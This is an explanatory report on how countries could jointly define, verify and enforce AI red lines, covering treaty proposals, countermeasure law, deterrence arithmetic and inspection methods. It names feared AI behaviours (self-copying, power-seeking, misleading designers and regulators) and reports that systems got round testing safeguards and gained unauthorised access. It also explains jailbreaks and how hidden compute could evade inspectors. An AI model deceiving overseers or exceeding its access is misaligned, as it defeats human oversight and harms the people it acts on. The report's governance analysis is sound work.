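# How countries could jointly enforce red lines for AI

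## What an AI red line is and what joint enforcement requires

An AI red line is a use, behaviour or development step of artificial intelligence (AI) that governments agree must not happen. It is a flat prohibition, whereas most AI rules require developers to assess a risk, document it and reduce it to a tolerable level, and then allow the work to continue. Proposed red lines include AI control over nuclear launches, AI help with biological weapons, and systems that copy themselves beyond human control.

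Enforcement is whatever other parties do to prevent, end or penalize a breach. Countries have good reasons to enforce red lines jointly, because a company that dislikes one country's ban can move its work to a country with laxer rules, anyone with a copy of a finished model and enough hardware can run it, and the harms that worry governments most, such as an engineered pandemic, would spread across borders. Measures range from company pledges and mutual review between governments, through trade restrictions and inspections, to sabotage and military force. Which of these a red line needs depends a good deal on verification (checking that another party is keeping its commitment), because states that can detect a breach early can use milder measures.

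### Three kinds of red line

A *use red line* bans something that people do with AI. The usual example is social scoring, in which an authority rates citizens by their conduct and gives or withholds services according to the score. The software itself may be legal, but an official who uses it this way commits an offence. A *behavioural red line* bans something that an AI system itself does, whether or not anyone asked for it. A system that copied itself to another computer without permission would cross such a line.

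Either kind of red line can cover the same subject. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' views and not the organisation's, uses surveillance as an example. A use red line forbids people to use AI for mass surveillance of public spaces. A behavioural red line requires a system to refuse to track the neighbours' movements, even when its owner wants help with home security. Since some owners will try to trick it, the system also has to resist "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, which makes it much harder to build.

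A *development red line* bans building or training systems past a stated size or capability, before anyone has used them. One example is a ban on training runs above a fixed amount of compute. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training compute in FLOP is about six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP to train.

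An outsider can also estimate compute from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and busy 40 per cent of the time, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Compute appeals to treaty drafters because inspectors can count physical things such as chips, buildings and power lines. But it is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold catches fewer of the systems it was meant to cover, while still catching large systems that are harmless.

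For an enforcer, the kinds of red line differ mainly in when they are breached. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on AI expect governments to enforce red lines on use as they police most human conduct, with penalties after a breach. For behavioural red lines they would add controls in advance, such as licensing or a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given application. A development red line is breached earlier still, during the training run, before anyone has been harmed. That timing is its great advantage, but it also makes the line hard to win support for, because it forbids training runs that might have turned out fine.

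A red line of any kind is hard to enforce if nobody can test whether it has been crossed. Russell and his colleagues want the prohibited conduct to be clear and measurable, obviously unacceptable, and the same everywhere. They admit that several of the red lines they propose don't meet these criteria. Whether a system has "advised" on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knew and intended, and defamation means different things in different countries.

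*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* offers a partial remedy for unclear red lines, which is to draw one boundary around plainly acceptable conduct and another around plainly unacceptable conduct, then shrink the grey area between them case by case. This works well for self-replication, because copying is an identifiable event, but poorly for "power-seeking", because a system that obtains more computing power to finish a user's task has, on some readings, already sought power. The essay also asks whether developers of large language models can prove that their systems will stay on the right side of a well-drawn line, and concludes that "probably they cannot".

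### From a scientists' statement to a missed deadline

Scientists took up the idea before diplomats did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers, published five red lines after meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and take part. No system should act to increase its power unduly, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out by itself cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines, an ability that would make tests for those lines of little use.

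Including the words "be able to" in a red line changes when it is crossed. A ban on self-copying is broken when a system copies itself, but if the ban covers being *able* to do so, the developer breaks it by building a system that can. The behavioural red line then becomes close to a development red line.

The Beijing signatories also sketched how governments might enforce the red lines. Each country would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and developers would bear the burden of proving compliance. An international audit would decide whether a country's rules met the global standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. This is a market access condition, a rule that only products or countries meeting a standard may trade in a market.

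Eighteen months later, a much broader group took the idea to the United Nations. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* opened on 22 September 2025, around the time of the General Assembly. It is managed by two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. Signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign leaves the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats but is more specific about enforcement. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license, audit and punish, and an impartial technical body would verify compliance, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

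The organisers' own roadmap was much more modest than the headline. Under it, states would either start a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or issue a joint ministerial statement launching them by the end of 2026. Treaty talks would only just have been opening by then, even if everything had gone to plan.

As of December 2026, the deadline is close, and there is no agreement of the kind the signatories wanted. Several declarations came out in the autumn. On 21 September, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing of advanced models before release and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the text is not binding and names no technical thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

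France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call, in which developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions regime. CeSIA, which co-manages the Global Call, judged that the text lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

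Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a two-year extension and no commitment to binding rules. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains that the talks run by consensus, so any single country can block a deal. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested they start with common safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

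So the closest thing to a replacement deadline is November 2027. Guterres leaves office before then, at the end of December, and someone else will have to hold governments to it. The deadline is also now for a risk management framework, which can consist entirely of tests and reports without prohibiting anything.

On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London for a closed-door session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. They came from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records broad agreement among them that gradual harmonisation was more feasible than an ambitious treaty, because competing governments would probably avoid binding constraints. The participants favoured writing red lines into public procurement, financing terms and sector regulations,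 drafting model laws that each country could adapt, and coordinating the enforcement of existing data protection, consumer and competition law.

The organisers wrote the summary themselves, give no vote counts, and say that the specific lines in it did not have full consensus, which limits its value as evidence. But The Future Society co-launched the campaign for an international agreement, so it had little reason to exaggerate a preference for anything less. The forecast about governments also held up well over the following year.

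It is less clear whether harmonisation works any better. Many of the same participants warned that red lines may remain purely symbolic without technical verification. Participants also identified coordination between the United States and China as a precondition for any universal red line on loss of human control over AI. Matching procurement rules among friendly countries will not provide that coordination.

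### Whether a commitment binds, can be checked, or has consequences

People discussing AI agreements tend to conflate whether a commitment is legally binding, whether others can check compliance, and whether a party that breaks it faces consequences. A commitment can have any one of these features without the others.

A binding commitment is an obligation under law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is equally binding but has a verification body, which according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

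A voluntary commitment, a public promise that creates no legal obligation, can be very easy to check. If a company promises to publish a safety report with every new model, anyone can look for the report. A government can also impose consequences on a country that never promised it anything, for example by stopping the sale of advanced chips to that country.

Making a red line legally binding mainly changes how other parties may respond to a breach, and does not make the breach easier to detect. When a state breaks a political promise, others can complain and withdraw favours, which they were already free to do. If it breaks a binding obligation, the states it has wronged may also take certain steps that would otherwise be unlawful. The effect is more direct inside a country, where regulators and courts can apply the obligation once parliament has written it into statute.

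### The order of responses

A graduated response is a fixed sequence of measures that become more severe if a breach continues. For an AI red line, other governments would probably start by publicly naming the breach and demanding an explanation. After that they might shut the violator out of joint research and expert bodies, then out of their markets. President Macron has already argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles, in a video address to the Barbados summit reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments would next cut off chips and cloud computing, then impose general trade and financial sanctions, then sabotage the offending project and, as the last step, use armed force.

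International lawyers sort these steps by legal basis, which gives a slightly different order. Publicity and withdrawn cooperation are acts of *retorsion*, which are unfriendly but lawful, and any state may use them at any time. Closing a market or stopping exports is also retorsion, unless a trade agreement guarantees access. In that case, the state must rely on either an exception in the agreement or a prior breach by the other state. If it relies on the breach, its response is a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that the law permits, within limits, against a state that has committed a breach. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, provided none of its five permanent members vetoes them. Force requires the Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence.

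If the order of the steps is fixed in advance, a violator knows that the consequences will get worse the longer it waits to stop, and each ally knows, before anyone is angry, what it will have to contribute. But the early steps are slow. Monthly meetings and written warnings may be enough for a data centre that is still being built, but they would be almost useless against a system that had already begun to spread copies of itself. An agreement would have to let the parties skip the early steps for such breaches.

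### Two legal meanings of proportionality

Proportionality requires that a response be no more severe than the breach and the response's aim justify. Lawyers apply it in two settings, with a different test in each.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the law of countermeasures in 2001 in Articles 49 to 54 of its Articles on State Responsibility. Courts and governments treat much of the text as a statement of customary law, although it is not a treaty. Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, not to punish it. The state does this by suspending obligations it owes the wrongdoer, as far as possible in a way that lets it resume them later. Article 50 prohibits some measures altogether, including the threat or use of force, violations of fundamental human rights, and interference with embassies and diplomats.

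Under the proportionality rule in Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. It need not be of the same kind as the breach, so a state could answer a forbidden training run with a trade measure. The International Court of Justice applied the proportionality requirement in a 1997 case. Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the Danube's flow for its own use. The court found the diversion disproportionate, even though Hungary had broken the treaty first.

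The remaining provisions are mostly procedural. Before acting, a state must call on the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although Article 52 allows urgent measures to preserve its rights in the meantime. It must suspend its measures if the wrong has stopped and the case is before a court that can make binding decisions, and under Article 53 it must end them as soon as the other state meets its obligations. Article 54 leaves open what states may do when they have not been injured themselves.

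That last gap matters for AI because it is often unclear whom a breach injures. If one party to a treaty trains a forbidden model and keeps it in a locked building, nobody has been harmed yet. Article 42, however, treats every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all the others with regard to keeping their own commitments, and the Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. A development red line looks very similar, since each party holds back only because the rest do. A red line against using AI for social scoring is different because a breach harms the violator's own citizens. Other governments would have to rely on Article 54, where the law is unsettled. Negotiators who want a firm right to respond would do better to write it into the agreement.

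The other setting is regulation, where a court asks whether a public measure burdens people more than its purpose warrants. The usual test, in EU law and in many national systems, has three steps. The measure must be suitable, meaning it advances a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning no milder measure would serve the aim equally well. Finally, its burdens must not be out of balance with its benefits. An outright ban can pass this test. In the *Fedesa* case of 1990, the European Court of Justice applied it to an EU ban on certain growth hormones in livestock and upheld the ban.

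A ban on training runs above some compute threshold, meant to keep AI from helping terrorists make a pathogen, is suitable if large models are what provide that help. Necessity is harder to show, because registration combined with testing before release might achieve the same aim with less restriction. In the last step, a court would weigh the medical research the ban prevents against the deaths it may avert. Because these numbers are so uncertain, judges would probably defer to the legislature.

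A joint regime has to satisfy both tests, but at different times. The regulatory test applies to the red line itself and to the burdens it places on people who have done nothing wrong. The countermeasures test, set out in Article 51, applies once a state has crossed the line and others break their own obligations in response. A chip embargo that is commensurate with the injury may still deprive hospitals and universities in the target country of chips, and their losses count for much less under Article 51 than under the regulatory test.

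### When compliance pays

How heavy does a penalty have to be before a government prefers to comply? Suppose that it is thinking of crossing a red line in secret, and that success would be worth G to it. The other parties catch the breach with probability p. They do so in time, so that the violator loses the gain, and they then impose a penalty that costs it S. With probability 1 − p nobody notices and the violator keeps G. The expected value of cheating is therefore

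(1 − p)G − pS.

Compliance brings neither gain nor penalty and is worth zero. It pays to comply when the expression above is negative, which rearranges to

S > (1 − p)G / p.

Better checking allows milder penalties. Suppose the gain from a breach, G, is 100 units. If the other countries catch one breach in five, p is 0.2 and the penalty must exceed 0.8 × 100 / 0.2, which is 400. If they catch four in five, p is 0.8 and the penalty need only exceed 0.2 × 100 / 0.8, which is 25. Detection is four times as likely but the necessary penalty is a sixteenth as large, because raising p both lowers the government's chance of enjoying the gain and raises its chance of being penalized.

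The condition can also be rearranged to show what share of breaches inspectors must catch, given the harshest penalty the parties are willing to impose: p > G / (G + S). If the penalty is capped at 25, inspectors must catch more than four in five breaches, and with no penalty they would have to catch every one.

The timing of detection also matters a good deal. If a violation is detected only after the violator has taken the gain, the condition becomes S > G / p. This always raises the required penalty by G, so the two penalties in the example rise from 400 to 500 and from 25 to 125.

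The law of countermeasures limits how far a coalition can use penalties to deter violations. The penalty needed to deter a violator depends on what it stands to gain and how likely it is to be caught, but Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury. A coalition with poor inspectors therefore cannot lawfully compensate by imposing countermeasures beyond that limit. It can use retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts), which has no such cap, agree on heavier penalties in the treaty itself, or improve its inspections.

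### Where the condition fails

The formula leaves out the harm to everyone else. That is tolerable when victims can recover, since a penalty that deters most breaches will keep the total damage down, but it is a serious omission when a single breach cannot be undone. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* holds that liability, fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. This seems right, because a government that expects a forbidden system to give it a decisive lead will put G very high, and may also expect to be too strong afterwards for anyone to penalise. If G is 10,000, the necessary penalty is 2,500 even when inspectors catch four breaches in five. The size of the punishment hardly matters in such a case, and the useful efforts are those that stop the project before it finishes.

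Deterrence also depends on credibility, because a violator may expect to suffer far less than the treaty threatens. Penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too, since chip makers lose customers and allies quarrel over exemptions. A permanent member of the Security Council can also veto measures against itself. If the violator believes that the others will impose the penalty with probability q, the condition becomes S > (1 − p)G / (pq). At p = 0.8, a penalty of 30 that is always imposed is enough to deter, but a penalty of 90 imposed one time in four is not, because its expected value is only 22.5. Coalitions should probably prefer responses that they can bear to repeat.

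The model assumes that a government weighs the consequences and chooses whether to breach a red line. But behavioural red lines restrict what AI systems do, which developers do not always foresee, so a breach can be unintended. The 22 leaders who signed the September call pointed to capable systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, according to Hindustan Times. If a state that tries to comply still faces the penalty with probability f, its expected penalty is fS, and the condition changes to S > (1 − p)G / (p − f). With f at 0.1, the necessary penalty doubles to 800 when p is 0.2 and rises slightly, to about 29, when p is 0.8. If f equals p, no penalty works, because a state that tries to comply is as likely to be penalised as one that cheats.

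The smallest penalties that make compliance pay, for a gain of 100, are as follows.

| Chance of detection (p) | Basic condition | Detection too late to deny the gain | Penalty follows one time in four | Accidents bring the penalty on one honest state in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 500 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 125 | 100 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 105 | 21 | 6 |

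Harsh treatment of accidents has another drawback that the table leaves out. Much of what outsiders learn about an AI failure comes from the developer, and a developer or government that expects the full penalty for an honest report will stop reporting. Detection then gets worse, which lowers p for deliberate breaches too. At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked for greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, Xinhua reports. To encourage such reports, an agreement would have to reserve its heavier responses for states that conceal an accident or let it continue, and ask only for disclosure and repair from those that report it promptly.

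## Checking compliance: what inspectors could and could not see

The penalty calculations above depend heavily on p, the chance of detection, which nobody has measured for AI. The best available guesses come from two long technical studies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It is a working paper from the research institute RAND and has not been formally peer reviewed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates dozens of measures by feasibility and preparation time.

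Both studies assume a capable opponent. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that would spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on fooling the inspectors. Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Their methods mostly cannot check smaller projects.

### Four claims and the weakest one

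In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, each state declares its large AI data centres and what it did with them. Inspectors then have to confirm four claims:

- The declared work took place as described.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
- No undeclared data centres exist.

If all four are true, nobody can have committed a large-scale breach.

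However, a violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of breaches inside declared data centres but only 30 per cent of those at hidden sites. The violator would build a hidden site, so p is 0.3. For a gain of 100 units, the penalty needed to deter it is then about 233, compared with about 5 if breaches could happen only in declared data centres.

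Using several methods to cover the same gap makes detection much more likely. If three independent methods each catch 40 per cent of breaches, the chance that all three miss a breach is 0.6³, or about 0.22. Together they catch 78 per cent, and the necessary penalty falls from 150 to 28. But the methods are rarely fully independent. A government that hides a building well enough from satellites has probably also kept the staff small and loyal.

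Baker and colleagues use "layer" to mean a family of similar methods that could cover all four claims by itself. They count six layers, three that rely on devices and three that rely on people.

### Devices in and around the chips

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. *Secure boot* is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved basic software. That software could then sign a record of each job, showing which code and data produced a model. Inspectors who analysed these records would spot false declarations and unlisted jobs. Designers could also make chips that refuse forbidden jobs, but that is enforcement as well as checking.

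This layer offers the clearest view of what a chip is doing but is also the furthest from being trustworthy. Several manufacturers already sell chips with such features, but Baker and colleagues expect capable attackers could defeat them. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in comparable security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also expresses doubt that current chips would withstand a state's efforts to defeat them.

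*Network taps*, the second layer, are separate devices that log a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors compare the sample with the declared work. Both governments would vet the devices, and technicians could add them to existing data centres. But tapping every link between chips would require changes to proprietary networking hardware, and taps placed further from the chips capture less of the traffic. Taps are also useless on encrypted data unless the operator shares the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, addresses part of this problem by offering raw evidence of how a cluster used its compute, but it does not cover undeclared chips.

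The third layer is *analog sensors*, such as power meters, thermometers and electromagnetic probes. Inspectors use the readings to estimate a site's total computing, then subtract the declared jobs and see whether enough is left over for a forbidden one. To confirm that the declared jobs were genuine, they rerun random segments of those jobs on computers that both sides trust.

How useful the sensors are depends on their margin of error. A site with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days in a year. If the estimate can be wrong by 10 per cent, 365,000 chip-days may go unexplained. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for a training run of roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a site ten times as large, the same percentage error would leave ten times as much unexplained. Baker and colleagues therefore see sensors as suited to agreements that can tolerate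 a modest amount of undeclared work.

These two layers are not ready either. Small error margins might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Scher and Thiergart estimated that designing a secure processor to sit beside existing chips in a tamper-proof box would take one to three years, and that putting better security into new chips would take two to five. Both estimates assume that the work is funded, but the main grants that Baker and colleagues could identify for one leading design came to $4.1 million in 2024.

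Scher and Thiergart also suggest a cruder measure that needs less new technology. Operators would divide their chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Training a large model across many groups requires the groups to exchange huge updates constantly, whereas answering users' text questions requires sending little data. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without reading any code. However, the restriction would hinder legitimate work with images and video, and better training methods may need less communication.

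### People who might talk

Large AI projects need many people, and some of them may disagree with what their government is doing. Under a *whistleblower programme*, the fourth layer, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and tell inspectors if these were false. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer could not easily cut off contact, and perhaps anonymity and rewards for staff. Staff could expose a breach of any of the four claims.

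There are many potential informants. Public credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these counts probably leave out many others, such as those who built and maintained the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that states would probably sign such an agreement only when concern about AI was widespread, which makes whistleblowers more likely. This argument seems fair for a commercial laboratory but is weaker for a secret state project, whose managers would choose staff for their loyalty and watch them closely. Fewer people will need to know about a project as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

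*Interviews*, the fifth layer, can draw information from people who don't mean to reveal it. Inspectors question staff about a narrow set of agreed topics and look for conflicting accounts. A group that has rehearsed its story may still deceive them. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

The sixth layer is *national intelligence*, meaning spies, intercepted communications and hacking. Its great advantage is that it doesn't require the other side's consent. Nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national agencies. But outsiders have trouble checking the evidence, and most countries gather little of their own. In an agreement that included China and the United States, smaller parties would have to trust each of the two to watch the other.

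Governments could start using all three personnel layers fairly soon, since they need no new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work, but they would at least make the technical layers harder to defeat. Anyone who wanted to tamper with a chip design, for example, would normally need several colleagues to approve the change.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

The most practical plan for the near term is a register of AI chips. Owners would report how many chips they have and where, and inspectors would visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample, install cameras and monitor the exits. Scher and Thiergart judge it technically feasible for governments to set up such a register within a year. The political obstacles are much greater, because the plan would give foreign inspectors lasting access to the sites.

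Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, advise inspectors to follow chips rather than look for buildings. Most data centres do no AI work, and one training run can be spread across several small sites. AI chips, however, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, where inspectors could start counting. Chips made before the counting began would be harder to track. They report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular facilities. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

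Satellite images, electricity records and surprise inspections of suspicious buildings can provide some evidence. Baker and colleagues classify satellite images and inspections for undeclared sites as supplements to the six layers, because a determined state could evade them. These methods may still force such a state to take expensive precautions that involve more contractors, any of whom might leak information.

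### Could 10,000 chips stay hidden?

The hidden 10,000-chip site described earlier could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, enough for a frontier training run in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3 model. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 16 times what the site could perform in 90 days. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, although developers seldom publish the figures.

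Whether the hidden site breaks a rule depends on where negotiators set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international controls. Four of them cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The site would reach the lowest cap in three days and 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, but would need about eight years to reach the highest.

A site of this size draws about 10 megawatts (MW), which is close to the limit of reliable satellite detection. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling equipment would make it stand out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. They acknowledge that their figure for the detection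 limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Even after detecting a building, inspectors would have to go inside to find out whether it held AI chips. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 MW, and many cryptocurrency mines use a similar amount of power.

These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide. A state that wanted to hide could spread its chips over smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 chips need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Training across sites would cost more, but a government might be able to afford it. The state could also use underground or disguised industrial buildings.

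Hiding the chips under the sea looks less attractive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined a cluster of 100,000 chips and found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians could not reach the hardware in a sealed capsule on the seabed. Construction would also be conspicuous, since only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables and fewer can handle power cables.

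A commercial site with 10,000 chips would be hard to miss, but a state that already had the chips and was prepared to pay for concealment could probably hide a site that size. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 chips, though they think one that large would be difficult to conceal. Ten thousand is only about 1 per cent of the chips that may remain unaccounted for, so the register and the whistleblowers matter more than the satellites.

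Inspectors would also have to catch a prohibited training run before it ended. If they visited every suspect building once a year, at a random time, they would have about a one in four chance of arriving during a particular 90-day run. A later visit might still find the chips, but the violator would already have the model.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

A fixed compute limit becomes less effective over time. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold every year as training methods improve. At that rate, 1,100 chips could do the work of 10,000 after two years, and about 120 would be enough after four. Chips also perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year, so with both trends combined, the electricity needed for the same result falls nearly fivefold annually.

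The table shows what this means for someone looking at the building from outside. Its last column assumes that the threefold rate continues.

| Chips | Power | Compute in 90 days | Visible cooling equipment | When it matches today's 10,000-chip run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, rare on a small building | Now |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | In about 2 years |
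| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Ordinary air-conditioning units, as on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings | In about 4 years |

The estimate of a threefold yearly fall is uncertain and rather old. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress could speed up if AI systems take over AI research. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the drop from 10,000 chips to 100 would take two years instead of four.

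Countries could keep lowering the limit, but the number of places to check would rise steeply. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and a mid-sized business normally draws about that much too. Eventually the limit would cover equipment that universities and private individuals own.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that tracking chips from the factory is much less affected by falling limits, since inspectors would follow each new chip regardless of how many it takes to break the rule. This is a good argument for starting early, because tracking new chips does nothing about those already sold without it, which become more useful each year as algorithms improve.

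Baker and colleagues concede that it is probably impossible to keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They propose using verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the capability spreads. Better algorithms also help the owners of large clusters, so the strongest models should keep coming from sites that are comparatively easy to find. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production or expensive experiments with new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues describe this as costly.

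Their reply works well for a rule that developers must test each new frontier model before release. It helps much less with a ban on models that can design a pathogen, because such models get cheaper to build every year but remain just as dangerous. A compute limit can delay them for perhaps a few years, which may be worthwhile if governments use the time.

### Why governments resist inspection

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because any inspection good enough to expose cheating may also expose weaknesses that a rival can exploit. This problem is acute for AI. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector who reads the code learns training methods that were very expensive to develop. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures this information would be as sensitive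 as the location of nuclear weapons.

Military secrets are at risk even when inspectors behave perfectly. More than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, so a search for AI chips would take inspectors through many buildings unrelated to the agreement, some of which run classified networks. A sensor from a rival state could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. A register of data centres would also serve as a list of targets, though Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

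Engineers have proposed several ways to let an inspector learn whether a rule was broken and very little else. One is confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties put encrypted data into a program they have both approved and receive only the agreed result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but because the partners were cooperating, the pilot shows little about how well the hardware would withstand a hostile government.

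A *trusted cluster* relies more on physical security. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected side controls the room and everything that leaves it. The inspected side loads its model and records, and the computers run the test and perhaps output only "pass" or "fail". Each side controls what it worries about most, which makes this one of the more convincing proposals. But both sides have to believe that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and Scher and Thiergart think establishing this could take years of joint work.

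Someone or something also has to decide what the test looks for, and Baker and colleagues compare three options. Fixed software leaks the least information, but its developers must foresee every way of cheating. Human inspectors can adapt, but they will remember what they saw. If AI auditors ever become reliable enough for the job, they could adapt too, and the parties could wipe the auditors' memories afterwards.

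Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access might be enough for some purposes. Inspectors would read the code for an approved, harmless job while measuring its power use. They would then monitor only the power use, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. They might have to live on site for a while with restricted contact with home. If AI is advancing quickly, what they learned could be out of date within months.

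None of these methods removes the conflict, so an agreement also needs rules for when a government refuses access. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal itself as a breach of procedure, so that the other parties would not have to prove what was in the building. When evidence is ambiguous, they would have inspectors start with questions and a focused investigation, then demand closer checks, and move to a temporary shutdown or partial penalties only if doubt remained. This would protect honest states from being punished for a faulty sensor.

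### Which red lines are hardest to check

The six layers work much better for some red lines than for others. Probably the easiest to check are large training runs, followed by deployment at scale, secret internal use, behaviours that a model may hide in tests, and finally a state's own military or police uses.

Inspectors would check large training runs first because these involve thousands of chips, months of work and usually hundreds of people, all of which give them something to observe. They could miss a hidden site, which is a serious weakness, but a violator would have to acquire a lot of equipment and keep many people quiet to use one.

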